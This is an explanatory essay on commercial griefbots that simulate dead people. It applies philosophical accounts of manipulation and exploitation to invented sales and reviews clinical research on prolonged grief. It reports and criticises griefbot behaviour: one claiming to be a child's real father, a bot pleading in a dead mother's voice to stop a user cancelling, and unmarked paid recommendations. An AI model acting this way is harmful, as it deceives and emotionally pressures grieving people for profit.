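# Selling AI to bereaved people: is it manipulation, and what limits does the evidence support?

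## What griefbots are and why their sale raises the question of manipulation

A griefbot is an AI system that imitates a particular dead person in text, voice or video. Writers also call it a deadbot, deathbot or generative ghost. Start-ups in Asia, Europe and North America sell griefbots, mostly to the family, partners and friends of the person who died. Some mourners build their own with ordinary chatbots.

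The seller of a griefbot knows that the customer has lost someone, often recently, and the product imitates that person. When is this an honest sale, and when is it manipulation, meaning roughly influence that bypasses or corrupts a person's judgement?

Some cases seem easy to judge. CBS News' *AI simulations of loved ones help some mourners cope with grief* recounts how Michael Bommer, who was dying of colon cancer, worked with a start-up, Eternos, on an AI version of himself after his wife Anett told him how much she would miss being able to ask him questions. The AI version could go on answering them. In an invented case from Spitale and Germani (2025), *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, a company collects data about a dead man, builds his avatar without anyone asking it to, and offers it to his grandchildren for a monthly fee. The scholar Craig Klugman likens this to an amusement park that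 photographs people on a ride and sells them the picture at the exit. Most real sales are harder to judge than either of these.

### How a griefbot is made

The maker starts with material about the dead person: text messages, emails, letters, social media posts, voice notes, or just a written description. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, then uses this material to hold a conversation. The model has learned from billions of words how sentences usually continue, and it writes a reply by predicting one piece of text after another. To make it sound like one person, the maker can prompt it or tune it. Prompting means giving the model the description and some samples of the person's writing, with an instruction to answer as that person would, without changing the model itself. Tuning means training the model further on the person's own messages so that its wording becomes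 more like theirs, which takes much more writing. A separate program can clone the person's voice from recordings and read the replies aloud, and another can animate a face.

A griefbot can be made largely by prompting an existing model. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, asked 16 people who had lost a relative or friend for a brief description of that person's character and way of talking. A researcher with the camera off pasted each description into OpenAI's GPT-4, along with an instruction on how to play the part, and relayed messages between ChatGPT and a Zoom chat window. The team had expected to edit the replies heavily but changed little.

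A griefbot may reflect little of the dead person. Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025) describes a "Dadbot" that the article's writer made from about a dozen of his or her father's emails and letters and a 100-word description. Some replies read like a news feed because the model fell back on generic English. Others sounded so much like the father that the writer came to see him a little differently. But a reply that sounds like him is not evidence that he would have given it. In *Synthetic afterlives*, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) tested four services on their own data. At one of them, You, Only Virtual, the bot kept repeating a line they had typed in about being funny and kind. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, says in NYU's *Looking for closure, a grandson built a ghost in the machine* that makers combine data from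 several sources in fairly arbitrary ways and might get an entirely different result if they repeated the process a day later.

Some products reply only with things the person really said. HereAfter AI and Almaya record people telling their stories while they are alive, and the software later finds the recording that best fits a relative's question. Séance AI and You, Only Virtual instead take writing samples, messages or voice recordings, often made for some other purpose, and generate sentences that the person never said.

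Products made before death tend to replay recordings, and most that generate new responses are made afterwards. An exception is the generative version of Jason Gowin, a living comedian from Pennsylvania, which You, Only Virtual hosts for his children to talk to. The timing matters for the ethics of the sale because someone who records their own griefbot has agreed to it and is often the buyer. The mourner then inherits the product and faces no sales pitch, at least until a subscription comes up for renewal. When a griefbot is built from data the dead person left behind, the buyer is usually the mourner.

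Bereaved people often make griefbots themselves, without a specialist seller. *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* describes a lab technician, Anthony, who built an imitation of his cousin on a general companion app a month after the cousin's death, and a man who cloned his mother's voice from more than 100 of her TikTok videos with the voice generator ElevenLabs. Others have used Replika, Character.ai, ChatGPT or Gemini. Nobody marketed a griefbot to these users, and the company behind the chatbot may not learn of the death until the user mentions it, so rules written only for griefbot companies would not cover these cases.

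### The choices a designer makes

In *Generative Ghosts*, Morris and Brubaker (2024) set out seven choices that shape such a system. The choice most relevant to manipulation is whether the bot speaks as the dead person or about them. In first-person mode, which they call reincarnation, the bot writes "I miss you" or "I love tulips" (examples from Manning and colleagues). In third-person mode, called representation, it writes that Jenny's favourite flower was the tulip.

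Besides choosing the bot's pronouns, the designer decides whether it talks of the person in the past tense, whether it uses their name, and whether it may claim to be alive or to have a soul. When Gowin's son asked the avatar whether it was his real dad, it answered yes, and the family had to instruct it to stop. Morris and Brubaker suspect that first-person mode is riskier for a spouse or parent than for Abraham Lincoln. Their paper gives reasons for this but reports no experiment. When Manning and colleagues later compared first-person and third-person modes, many participants talked to the third-person version as if it were the person.

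There are six other choices. A griefbot may be created by the person it imitates or by somebody else, with or without permission. It may begin operating during that person's life, answering their email for instance, and continue after the death, or it may begin only afterwards. There may be one version for everybody or several, so that the widow and the work friends hear different things. It may stay fixed at the date of death or keep changing, which for the parents of a dead child determines whether the imitation grows up. It may exist only in a chat window or have a body, as a robot or a figure in virtual reality. It may also imitate a pet instead of a person.

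Morris and Brubaker's term "generative ghost" excludes bots that only replay old material but includes future bots that might act on behalf of the dead, for example by earning money for the family.

### From private memorials to a business

In 2016 the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot out of messages from her best friend, Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. At first it replied with the best-fitting sentence from his messages, and her team later had it write new sentences in his style. Around the same time the journalist James Vlahos built a "Dadbot" to preserve the stories of his dying father, a project that grew into HereAfter AI. In 2018 the futurist Ray Kurzweil and his daughter Amy, a cartoonist, made a bot of Ray's father that answered only in exact quotations. These were acts of mourning by people who had unusual skills or connections and had not been sold a product.

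In 2020, the video game designer Jason Rohrer opened the practice to the public with Project December, a site where users could make a chatbot of anyone, real or fictional. A year later, the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that Joshua Barbeau had used it to talk to a simulation of his fiancée, eight years after her death. The site ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 model until OpenAI cut off the site's access for a time. Spitale and Germani attribute this to worries about bots that mimic real people without their consent. Rohrer's site continued with other models.

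In China, where many families honour their ancestors with regular rituals, developers reported a surge in demand, and one engineer said he had helped more than 600 families "achieve reunion" with their dead. Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?* names two companies, Silicon Intelligence and Super Brain, that build griefbots from text, photos, audio and video. The start-up 2wai began with avatars for influencers and public figures. According to Baxter, in *If you could speak to your dead grandmother forever, would you?*, it turned to dead relatives after realising how much more attention the controversial use would bring.

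Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) describes a growing market, but its size is easy to overstate. NPR's *AI 'deadbots' are persuasive* (2025) gives a forecast of nearly $80 billion within a decade, but that figure covers the whole business of managing people's digital assets after death, including griefbots. One of the better-known specialist griefbot companies, You, Only Virtual, counts its users in the thousands.

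### Why mourners, and why the seller's knowledge matters

Bereavement is having lost someone to death. Grief is the emotional, mental and bodily response to that loss. A person is vulnerable, in the sense relevant to selling, when others could harm or take advantage of them more easily than usual. A vulnerable person can still be competent. A widow may run a company well in the month after the funeral and still find it very hard to refuse an offer of an AI imitation of her husband's voice.

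Mary-Frances O'Connor, a psychologist at the University of Arizona who studies grief with brain imaging, told Scientific American that the brain encodes a loving relationship as everlasting, and that grieving means slowly learning that the person is gone. In the first shock, people are often convinced that the person is still present, and in one study about a third felt that the dead had contacted them. A griefbot that answers in the dead person's voice reaches people while they are still learning to accept the loss. Robert Neimeyer, a therapist and professor at the University of Memphis, worries more about the 7 to 10 percent of bereaved people who are always fearful and insecure in their relationships, and who he thinks could become addicted. Both are giving informed opinions, as there are few rigorous studies of griefbots.

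Companies routinely sell to people who are ill, lonely or in debt, but selling griefbots deserves separate attention for two reasons. First, almost everyone who lives long enough is bereaved, so it is hard to dismiss protection for mourners as a favour to the unusually weak. Second, the seller knows that the customer is grieving. A company that asks a man to upload his dead wife's messages can't claim, as a casino or a social network can, that it couldn't tell which of its customers were struggling.

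The company doesn't know how he is doing. Barbeau came to Project December eight years after his loss. Of the 16 volunteers in Manning and colleagues' study, only two had lost the person within the past year, and three had lost them twenty or more years before. Study volunteers aren't customers, but these cases show that a bereaved person may not be in the first shock of grief.

### Where manipulation could come in

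Manipulation could happen when a griefbot is sold, during a conversation with it, or when somebody else uses the dead person's voice. A company may behave well at one of these points and badly at another.

James Hutson, an AI researcher at Lindenwood University, says in CP24's *How AI-powered ‘deadbots’ are bringing loved ones back to life* (2025) that the companies selling griefbots are "really pulling on your heartstrings in vulnerable periods." Séance AI's marketing copy promises that "love endures beyond the veil". When You, Only Virtual launched, it approached funeral homes, which deal with people soon after a death, though funeral directors have not been eager. Its founder, Justin Harrison, rejects the charge that such firms turn the dead into merchandise. He points to the free version of his product and says that the predatory business is the wider deathcare industry. An advert also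 isn't manipulative merely because it is emotional. A critic would have to show that the pitch bypasses the customer's judgement, for example by hinting that paying will put them in touch with the actual dead person.

Once a customer has signed up, the griefbot can influence them through its own messages. Morris and Brubaker worry about push notifications that draw mourners into sessions at times they didn't choose, and suggest that griefbots should perhaps reply only when messaged. O'Connor singles out a bot that asks the user not to end the conversation, a request that would be a nuisance from an ordinary app but could be hard to refuse in a dead mother's voice.

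Users generally know they are talking to software, and Amy Kurzweil and the philosopher Daniel Story think this helps a lot. They compare griefbots to novels and films, whose characters move people who know they are fictional. Melissa Lunardini, chief clinical officer of the grief support service Help Texts, is less sure. She describes people who know that the griefbot is a program but still feel, underneath, that it is more. If Lunardini is right, an on-screen disclaimer would not change that feeling, and few users hold the false belief it would correct.

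Some people use griefbots to influence others. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, who died in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, had an avatar of him argue for tougher gun laws in an interview with the journalist Jim Acosta. In an Arizona court in 2025, the family of Chris Pelkey, who was killed in a road-rage shooting, played a video of his avatar at the shooter's sentencing. Pelkey's sister had written the words. The judge called the statement genuine and imposed the maximum sentence, and NPR counts the case among those where griefbots "have the power to persuade". The case is weak evidence for that, because the avatar spoke of forgiveness, and it isn't clear whether the video made the judge harsher or more lenient, if it affected him at all.

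Commercial influence could be less obvious. Alex Quinn, whose company owns the griefbot maker StoryFile, told NPR that he wouldn't want his grandmother's avatar to say anything inauthentic, but also that avatars could "probe for information" about what the living like to buy. Morris and Brubaker warn that criminals might take over a griefbot and speak through it, and that an abusive husband might design one to go on tormenting his family. They also mention Super Brain, which already offers phone and video calls from replicas of the dead. Some customers reportedly use these calls to avoid telling an elderly relative that someone has died. The relative didn't buy the service or agree to it, and doesn't know that the caller is a griefbot.

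## Philosophical accounts of manipulation, applied to a sale to a mourner

People use the word "manipulation" for a wide range of tactics. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, since revised) begins with a man, Irving, who has tried and failed to change a woman's mind by giving her reasons. He could now charm her, exaggerate, nag, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgement, or threaten to sulk. Most people would call nearly all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common, since some trick her and others wear her down. Defining manipulation as everything between giving reasons and using force doesn't help much, because that would include dressing up for a job interview, which isn't manipulative.

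Philosophers have proposed several narrower definitions of manipulation, which give the same result in flagrant cases but different results for some of the sales that matter most here. It therefore helps to test them on a few specific sales.

### Four invented sales

All four of these cases are invented.

In case A, the archive, a retired teacher in good health pays a company a one-time price, listed on its website, to record her life stories. After her death, her son can ask the software questions, and it plays whichever recording fits best, never making up a sentence.

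In case B, the obituary advert, a company's software scans newspaper obituaries. Six days after a man's wife dies, an advert on his phone offers him conversations with an AI imitation of her. Everything in the advert is true, including the price, but it doesn't mention the obituary.

In case C, the plea to stay, a woman has been using the free trial of a griefbot that imitates her mother. On the last evening, she types that she is going to bed and won't be subscribing. The bot answers in her mother's voice, "Don't go yet, love. Stay with me," and the next screen prompts her for her card number. The bot's reply is an example of farewell pressure, which here means an emotional message that is sent when a user tries to leave and makes leaving harder.

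Case D, the recommendation, adapts a scenario from *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024), which describes an imaginary service, MaNana, that imitates dead grandmothers. Its user Bianca lost her grandmother seven years ago and misses her but is no longer grieving. She can't afford 50 euros a month, so she takes the free version, whose terms allow occasional adverts. She is impressed at first, but one evening, as she cooks carbonara from her grandmother's recipe, the bot advises her to order a portion from a delivery service instead. Bianca starts to see the bot as a puppet of big corporations and feels she has disrespected her grandmother's memory. She also finds that she can delete her account but not the bot. In case D, a grandson has accepted the same terms, but nothing marks the recommendation as an advert, and he orders without noticing that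 it is one.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. Manipulators influence people in ways that they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of, usually by exploiting a weakness in how they make decisions. This explains why people feel like puppets when they discover that someone has manipulated them. It also separates manipulation from persuasion and from coercion, such as armed robbery, because both happen in the open.

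The best objection to the hidden-influence account is that some manipulation is done openly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice sees exactly what he is doing, but she feels terribly guilty and cancels. Defenders of the account can answer that the decision was still hers because she saw the guilt trip for what it was, even if she decided for a poor reason. Many people will find that answer hard to accept.

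In Noggle's own account, first published in 1996, manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it fixes on something that matters less to the choice. Iago does all of this to Othello. But a person who gives in to nagging may believe nothing false and feel nothing inappropriate. Noggle has recently widened the account to cover nagging and similar tactics by adding another kind of mistake, acting against your own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince people.

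Versions of the account also differ on whether the manipulator must regard the belief or emotion as faulty or whether it must really be faulty. The difference would matter for a founder who sincerely believes that his griefbot reunites families, because on the first version he can spread this belief without manipulating anyone.

Other philosophers think of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset if he doesn't. The doctor has neither convinced nor forced him, but he finds it awkward and difficult to refuse. Joel Rudinow added that pressure is manipulative only when it is aimed at a weakness that the manipulator thinks will make the target unable to resist. Pressure can't explain all manipulation, because pure trickery involves none, and most philosophers who write about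 pressure claim only that it explains some. These accounts also leave unclear how much pressure is too much, since every sale with a deadline applies a little.

On Klenk's account, someone manipulates you if they choose a way of getting you to do something without caring whether it shows you any reasons you have for doing it. The method may happen to show you good reasons, but they would have used it even if it had shown you none. Klenk first called this "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) he prefers "indifference", because manipulators are often very careful. He also extends the account from intentions to functions. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, which explains its design even if no employee set out to trap anyone.

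The account's breadth is a problem. It counts as manipulators both politicians who use sound arguments only because they win votes and parents who coax small children without explaining themselves. Klenk accepts these results, partly because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition and suspects that it is often permissible with young children. But he concedes that it remains a challenge to avoid labelling too many AI systems manipulative. Much ordinary advertising would also count as manipulation.

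Some philosophers doubt that any definition will work. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them essential, such as exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and having unwanted effects on the target. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. This is a good way to approach the disagreements below.

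### Exploitation

A seller can also treat a customer unfairly without influencing her judgement. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's situation. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that it can happen even when both sides consent and gain. Suppose a tug captain charges the owner of a sinking ship ten times the normal fee. The owner knows all the relevant facts, agrees, and is delighted to have his ship back, but he still has a complaint about the fee. Wertheimer's standard for fair terms is roughly the price that a competitive market would produce, where a seller can't use a buyer's desperation to charge more.

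Wertheimer took seriously a puzzle about this case. If the captain had no duty to help, he could have sailed past and left the owner much worse off, so how can it be worse to help on unfair terms than not to help? A griefbot company could make the same point about a widower who pays too much for an imitation of his wife and treasures it. I don't think this defeats the widower's complaint, because he can be glad that the product exists and still object that the company overcharged him.

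The yardstick is harder to apply to griefbots than to tugs because there are few specialist companies and no settled price. And after a woman has talked to one company's version of her mother for six months, a rival's version may not feel like the same product to her, even if it is cheaper.

### How the cases come out

| Account | A: archive | B: obituary advert | C: plea to stay | D: recommendation |
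|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |
| Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes | No |
| Indifference to reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exploitation | No, at a fair price | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms |

The archive passes every test, at least if the company publishes its price and terms to inform the buyer. But this result applies only to the teacher who buys it. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska imagine another service, Stay, in which a dying father secretly makes a griefbot of himself and prepays for twenty years. His son ignores the invitation to talk to it and gets a barrage of reminders, some of them written by the imitation of his father. His daughter finds the daily conversations draining and asks the company to switch the bot off, but the company refuses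 because its contract is with the father. So a purchase can be fair to the buyer and still burden the people who inherit it. Case A avoids this because the archive plays only when the son asks it something.

The accounts differ most on the obituary advert. On the hidden-influence account, it is manipulative because the widower doesn't know why he is seeing it. If the company added the line "We are showing you this because your wife's obituary appeared on Tuesday," that account would give little basis for calling the advert manipulative, though many people would find it more offensive than before.

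Noggle's account has a different difficulty with this case. The advert makes the widower long for his wife, but longing is appropriate six days after her death, so a critic has to find the fault elsewhere. The longing may crowd out everything else he would normally consider, such as the cost or whether he would want this in a year, or he may simply be exhausted. Michael Cholbi has suggested that manipulators can wear down people's resistance and get them to form intentions that don't reflect their considered values, although later experiments have cast doubt on ego depletion, the psychological theory he draws on. Whether a widower is in such a state in the first week is a question for psychology.

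The advert counts as manipulation on Klenk's account if the company picked the first week because people click more then. But an ordinary car advert may well count too, so this is a weak objection. I think a truthful version of this advert is better criticised as intrusive, or as exploitative if the company charges the newly bereaved more than it charges others.

The hidden-influence account is the only one that doesn't clearly count the plea to stay as manipulation, because the woman can see the message and can probably guess its purpose. She may not know how the company arrived at it, though, for instance by testing several farewells on other customers. The other accounts all count the plea as manipulation, but for different reasons. Her guilt at leaving is misplaced, because nobody will be lonely when she closes the app, and the message works by mixing that guilt with her sadness about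 her mother, which is not misplaced. The plea also pressures her by making it painful to leave, and it is aimed at the person likely to feel that pain most. It also gives her no reason to think that the subscription is worth the money.

The case is harder if nobody wrote the plea. A language model might produce it without being told to, or the company's software might try out many messages and keep the ones after which people pay. Some philosophers would say that there is no manipulation without intent, and others that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another option, calling the system manipulative because its designer didn't take enough care to prevent this. Marcia Baron says something similar about people, that it is enough for manipulation if you want someone to do something and are reckless about how you get them to do it. This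 seems the right standard for a company that profits from the message, because otherwise the company could avoid the charge by letting software find a message that its staff would have been ashamed to write.

In the recommendation case, the grandson trusts his grandmother's taste in food, so a recommendation from her would have been a reason to order. But she didn't recommend the restaurant, and a delivery company paid for the sentence. This fits well with Claudia Mills's description of manipulation as offering "bad reasons, disguised as good". Nothing pressured him to order, since he could easily have ignored the suggestion. A clear label would make the influence much less hidden, but it might not remove all of the misplaced trust, because he would still hear the recommendation in her voice.

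The recommendation case is less clearly exploitative than it looks. The grandson gets for free a service that costs other people 50 euros a month, so judged by price alone he may have a good deal. So may the woman in case C, if the subscription is cheap. A company can manipulate someone into a fair bargain, and it can exploit someone without manipulating them, so protecting mourners from both requires looking at the sales method and the terms separately.

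Calling a sale manipulative doesn't quite settle whether the seller did wrong. If an interrogator plays on a terrorist's emotions to find out where she hid a bomb, most people would think he acted rightly. Many philosophers think there is a presumption against manipulation that special circumstances can defeat or outweigh, but it is difficult to think of any that would do so for the sale of a subscription. Philosophers disagree about where the presumption comes from. One popular answer is that manipulation interferes with a person's autonomy, roughly their ability to run their life by their own judgement.

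### Lindemann's argument from dependence

Autonomy is also central to the best-developed philosophical case against selling griefbots freely, Lindemann's *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’* (2022). Lindemann examines how griefbots affect the living, whereas earlier writers had mostly asked whether they violate the dignity of the dead.

The argument begins with the way people arrange their surroundings to manage their feelings, for example by making one playlist for parties and another for relaxing after a stressful day. A griefbot can help people manage grief in the same way. The user turns to it when the pain is bad and comes to trust it. Lindemann borrows an example from the philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler, in which Stella talks every night to an imitation of her grandmother Jean. She tells it about her day and still feels connected to Jean.

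Krueger and Osler consider this a good thing, but Lindemann thinks it leaves Stella exposed. Many bereaved people keep a lasting relationship with the person who died, called a continuing bond, which may be entirely inward. Lindemann argues that this bond normally becomes a comforting presence that the mourner carries within herself and can't easily lose. Stella's bond is still partly outside her, in a product. Deleting the product may feel like losing her grandmother again, so she may not feel able to do it.

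The company can now take advantage of her. It can raise the fee, knowing that she is unlikely to leave. It can study her conversations to learn what keeps her talking, or have the imitation of Jean recommend a T-shirt by saying "I think this would look gorgeous on you". In the University of Cambridge's account of his research, Hollanek says that strong emotional bonds with griefbots will make people "particularly vulnerable to manipulation".

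Lindemann's claim about dignity rests on harm, because dignity in this account requires that nobody intentionally damage a person's psychological health and that others take steps to prevent unnecessary damage. Griefbots may do such damage by making it easy to pretend that the dead person isn't quite gone. Lindemann acknowledges that there was no empirical evidence on how griefbots affect grief, and thinks they might help some people whose grief has stayed severe for a long time. For these reasons, the paper proposes regulating griefbots as medical devices.

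The dignity half of the argument can't be stronger than the evidence of harm, and in 2022 there wasn't any. The autonomy half requires only that some users become attached enough to find quitting very painful. That is easy to believe, though how many do is unknown.

But attachment alone can't be what reduces autonomy. People depend on their friends, churches and antidepressants, and would find it dreadful to give them up, yet we don't usually think this makes them less free. Stella's case differs because a company owns the thing she depends on and can change its price or behaviour, or shut it down, whenever it likes. If this difference is what matters, the argument is mainly an objection to selling griefbots on terms that the company can change after the customer has become attached. It would have much less force against software that Stella ran on her own computer, or against the archive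 in case A.

Sarah Buss has questioned the link between manipulation and autonomy. She argues that a manipulator usually leaves you to make your own choice and merely hopes to influence it. Her argument has some force against worries about the T-shirt, since Stella can look at it and decide that it's ugly. It is less convincing as a reply to the worry about dependence, because leaving has become too painful for Stella.

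### Photographs, graves and respect for mourners

A defender of griefbots can point out that mourners already keep photographs, visit graves and save voicemails, all of which stir up longing. A photographer who sells a widow a framed portrait of her husband profits from her grief, but few people would call that manipulation.

Lindemann replies that letters can't answer a mourner. Stella can reread what Jean wrote, but only a griefbot can respond to what happened to her today, in words Jean never wrote. This difference doesn't show that griefbots are worse than letters. Many mourners would say that they want a griefbot precisely because they can ask it something new.

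A better reply is that a photograph, unlike a griefbot, can't adapt what it shows or when it appears to make the widow spend more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that was originally a reply to people who say that a doctor who deliberately frames a patient's options in one way isn't manipulating anyone, because the doctor has to frame them somehow. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a mourner will meet painful reminders everywhere, but that doesn't entitle a company to produce one on purpose when it wants her card number. The comparison with photographs therefore works quite well as a defence of the archive and of a griefbot that speaks only when spoken to, but not as a defence of the plea to stay.

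The other reply is that this concern insults the bereaved. A widower of 60 who buys a griefbot may know perfectly well what he is doing. Outsiders who assume that grief or a clever company must have made the decision for him are treating him as incompetent because he chose something they find creepy. Sarah Skwire made a similar complaint about a book by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, which describes many sales practices as manipulative. She thought Akerlof and Shiller inferred manipulation from purchases they considered foolish, and she saw contempt for poorer people in that. Whether or not Skwire was right about the book, Noggle's encyclopedia entry treats her complaint as a warning that it would be unjust to use the idea that manipulation undermines people's choices to dismiss choices we don't understand.

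This is a serious objection to only some positions. It counts against inferring manipulation from the purchase alone, as if a woman who paid for a chatbot of her mother must have been manipulated. It also counts against rules that would keep griefbots from competent adults who want them. Lindemann's proposal would do this by limiting griefbots to people with a diagnosed grief disorder, and Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska call it too restrictive.

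But the complaint about the plea to stay was that the woman had made up her mind and the company used her mother's voice to change it without giving her a reason. Objecting to that takes her decision seriously, whether or not she should subscribe. The paternalism objection can even apply to the companies, because a griefbot might manipulate users for their own good. For example, an imitation mother might make her daughter feel guilty until she sees a doctor. The visit might help her a lot, but many people would still feel that the designers should have found a more honest way to encourage it.

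### Whether knowing it is a machine defeats the charge

Griefbots are usually defended on the grounds that their users aren't fooled, and Amy Kurzweil and Daniel Story's comparison with novels relies on the same claim. This defence has some merit, but there are several senses in which a user might "know" that a griefbot isn't the dead person.

If a user knows that she is talking to software, the company hasn't deceived her about who is speaking. That knowledge is irrelevant to the obituary advert, because the widower hasn't spoken to any griefbot yet. In the recommendation case, the grandson knows that his grandmother is dead and that a program is producing the words, but he doesn't know the fact he needs, which is that a delivery company paid for some of them.

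Klenk argues that a user who knows all of this, including the commercial motive, can still be manipulated. He gives the example of Zaire, an expert in online marketing who had no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore the adverts, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk thinks that the adverts are manipulative, and that they seem worse because they work on someone so well informed.

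I'm not sure Zaire's case proves this. Someone could say the adverts merely raised a question she had reason to think about at 30. The plea to stay is a clearer example, because it raises no question the woman would benefit from considering. She can know that the message is automatic and that the company wants her money, and still find it unbearable to cut off her mother's voice.

Klenk has another argument that doesn't depend on how we react to examples. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by appealing to the buyer's pride. If manipulation has to be hidden, whether he manipulates a buyer depends on whether that buyer sees through him, even if he behaves identically towards everyone. This view could also lead people to conclude that the solution is to train customers to be more alert, which seems a particularly unfair burden to put on people in the first weeks of grief.

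One way to resist this is to separate trying to manipulate someone from succeeding. The salesman tried to manipulate both buyers and succeeded with one. Klenk considers this reply and notes that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition requires success. The distinction still helps us judge companies, whichever definition we prefer. Bianca recognised that the carbonara suggestion was an advert, and it put her off the whole service, while the grandson in case D ordered dinner. The company had done much the same thing to both of them, even though Bianca's knowledge protected her from the purchase.

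Novels also differ from the plea to stay in when the customer pays. A reader who cries over a character's death has usually bought the book already, and the character can't ask her for more money. In the plea to stay, the company needs the customer's feeling to make the sale. A novelist could do something similar by publishing a story in instalments and ending each one at an agonising moment, and perhaps that is mildly manipulative too. But the reader of a serial is anxious about a fictional character, while the woman in case C has lost her mother.

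## Clinical research on prolonged grief

The widower in case B, who sees the obituary advert six days after his wife's death, can't have prolonged grief disorder, because it can't be diagnosed until at least six months after a death. Research on the disorder can't show whether he was in a fit state to judge the advert. It is more useful for identifying which bereaved people are still in serious trouble much later, and how a griefbot might make things worse for them.

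Prolonged grief disorder is a diagnosis for grief that stays intense and disabling well beyond the period most people need. The World Health Organization added it to its manual, ICD-11, in 2018, and the American Psychiatric Association added it to its own, DSM-5-TR, in 2022. The two manuals use the same name but define the disorder differently.

| | ICD-11 | DSM-5-TR |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time | 6 months, or longer where mourning normally lasts longer | 12 months since the death (6 for children and adolescents) |
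| Core symptom (at least one) | Persistent, pervasive longing for the dead person, or preoccupation with them | Intense yearning for the dead person, or preoccupation with thoughts or memories of them, nearly every day for the past month |
| Other symptoms | Intense emotional pain, for example sadness, guilt, anger, denial, blame, difficulty accepting the death, feeling one has lost part of oneself, inability to feel positive, numbness, difficulty with social or other activities. No minimum number | At least three of eight: feeling that part of oneself has died, disbelief, avoiding reminders that the person is dead, intense emotional pain, difficulty returning to ordinary life, numbness, feeling that life is meaningless, intense loneliness |
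| Effect on life | Significant impairment | Significant distress or impairment |
| Norms | Clearly exceeds what the person's culture or religion expects | The same |
| Other explanations | None listed | Another mental disorder, a medical condition or a drug doesn't explain the symptoms better |

Treml, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*, applied both definitions to questionnaire answers from 1,062 bereaved people in a representative German sample. They found that 4.7 percent met the DSM-5-TR criteria and 5.4 percent met the ICD-11 criteria when ICD-11 required at least one accompanying symptom. Only 41 people met both sets of criteria. The ICD-11 figure rose to 6.8 percent when the team required only that the loss be at least six months old, rather than that the feelings themselves had lasted that long.

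In the same sample, 23.4 percent often or always longed for the person who had died, about five times as many as had the disorder. So missing a parent badly enough to want a griefbot isn't a sign of illness, and neither manual lists a continuing bond with the dead as a symptom.

### Whether the diagnosis treats sorrow as illness

The psychiatrist Allen Frances, who led work on an earlier edition of the DSM, thinks the new diagnosis is a big mistake. "There can never be a uniform expiration date on normal grief," he writes, and he expects the label to stigmatise mourners and expose them to drugs they don't need. Another psychiatrist, Paul Appelbaum, replied in The Hospitalist that the criteria make every effort to exclude people grieving normally. *In Defense of Disordered Grief*, published by Psychiatry at the Margins, tries to correct the common misreading that either manual classes grief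 as an illness on the first anniversary of a death. Both manuals also require the mourner to have the other symptoms, and those symptoms must disrupt her life.

A more difficult objection is that any threshold between normal and disordered grief is partly arbitrary. *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR* (Eisma, 2023), a review of the controversy, describes two statistical studies that looked for a natural break between the two and found only differences of degree. Experts also disagree about what normal grief is. Eisma points out that in a national Swedish sample of parents who had lost a child to cancer, about one in three probably had the disorder, and it is strange to call such a common response to a terrible event abnormal.

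An arbitrary cutoff for diagnosing prolonged grief can still be useful. Blood pressure has no natural cutoff either, and doctors treat people whose readings are high. In many countries, mourners also need a diagnosis before an insurer or health service will pay for therapy, so those without one could miss out on treatment.

Frances, with Kara Thieleman and Joanne Cacciatore, has also asked bereaved people about their grief and the diagnosis. The vast majority considered their grief normal and very few thought the diagnosis would help them, according to *Is Grief a Disorder?*, an article on Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most bereaved people's grief is also normal by the manuals' standards.

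The dispute matters for Lindemann's proposal to limit griefbots to people with a diagnosed grief disorder. A mourner just below the diagnostic threshold would have no access, although her grief might differ little from that of someone just above it. Those who qualified would have to accept a label that carries stigma. Eisma reviews experiments in the Netherlands, Germany and Australia in which members of the public read descriptions of bereaved people. Participants attributed more negative traits to those with prolonged grief disorder and wanted to keep more distance from them.

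### How many people have it

Writers on griefbots often cite two rates of prolonged grief, 9.8 percent after natural deaths and 49 percent after unnatural ones. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), for example, use both in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* to argue that new kinds of help are urgently needed. Both figures come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and both require more caution than writers usually show.

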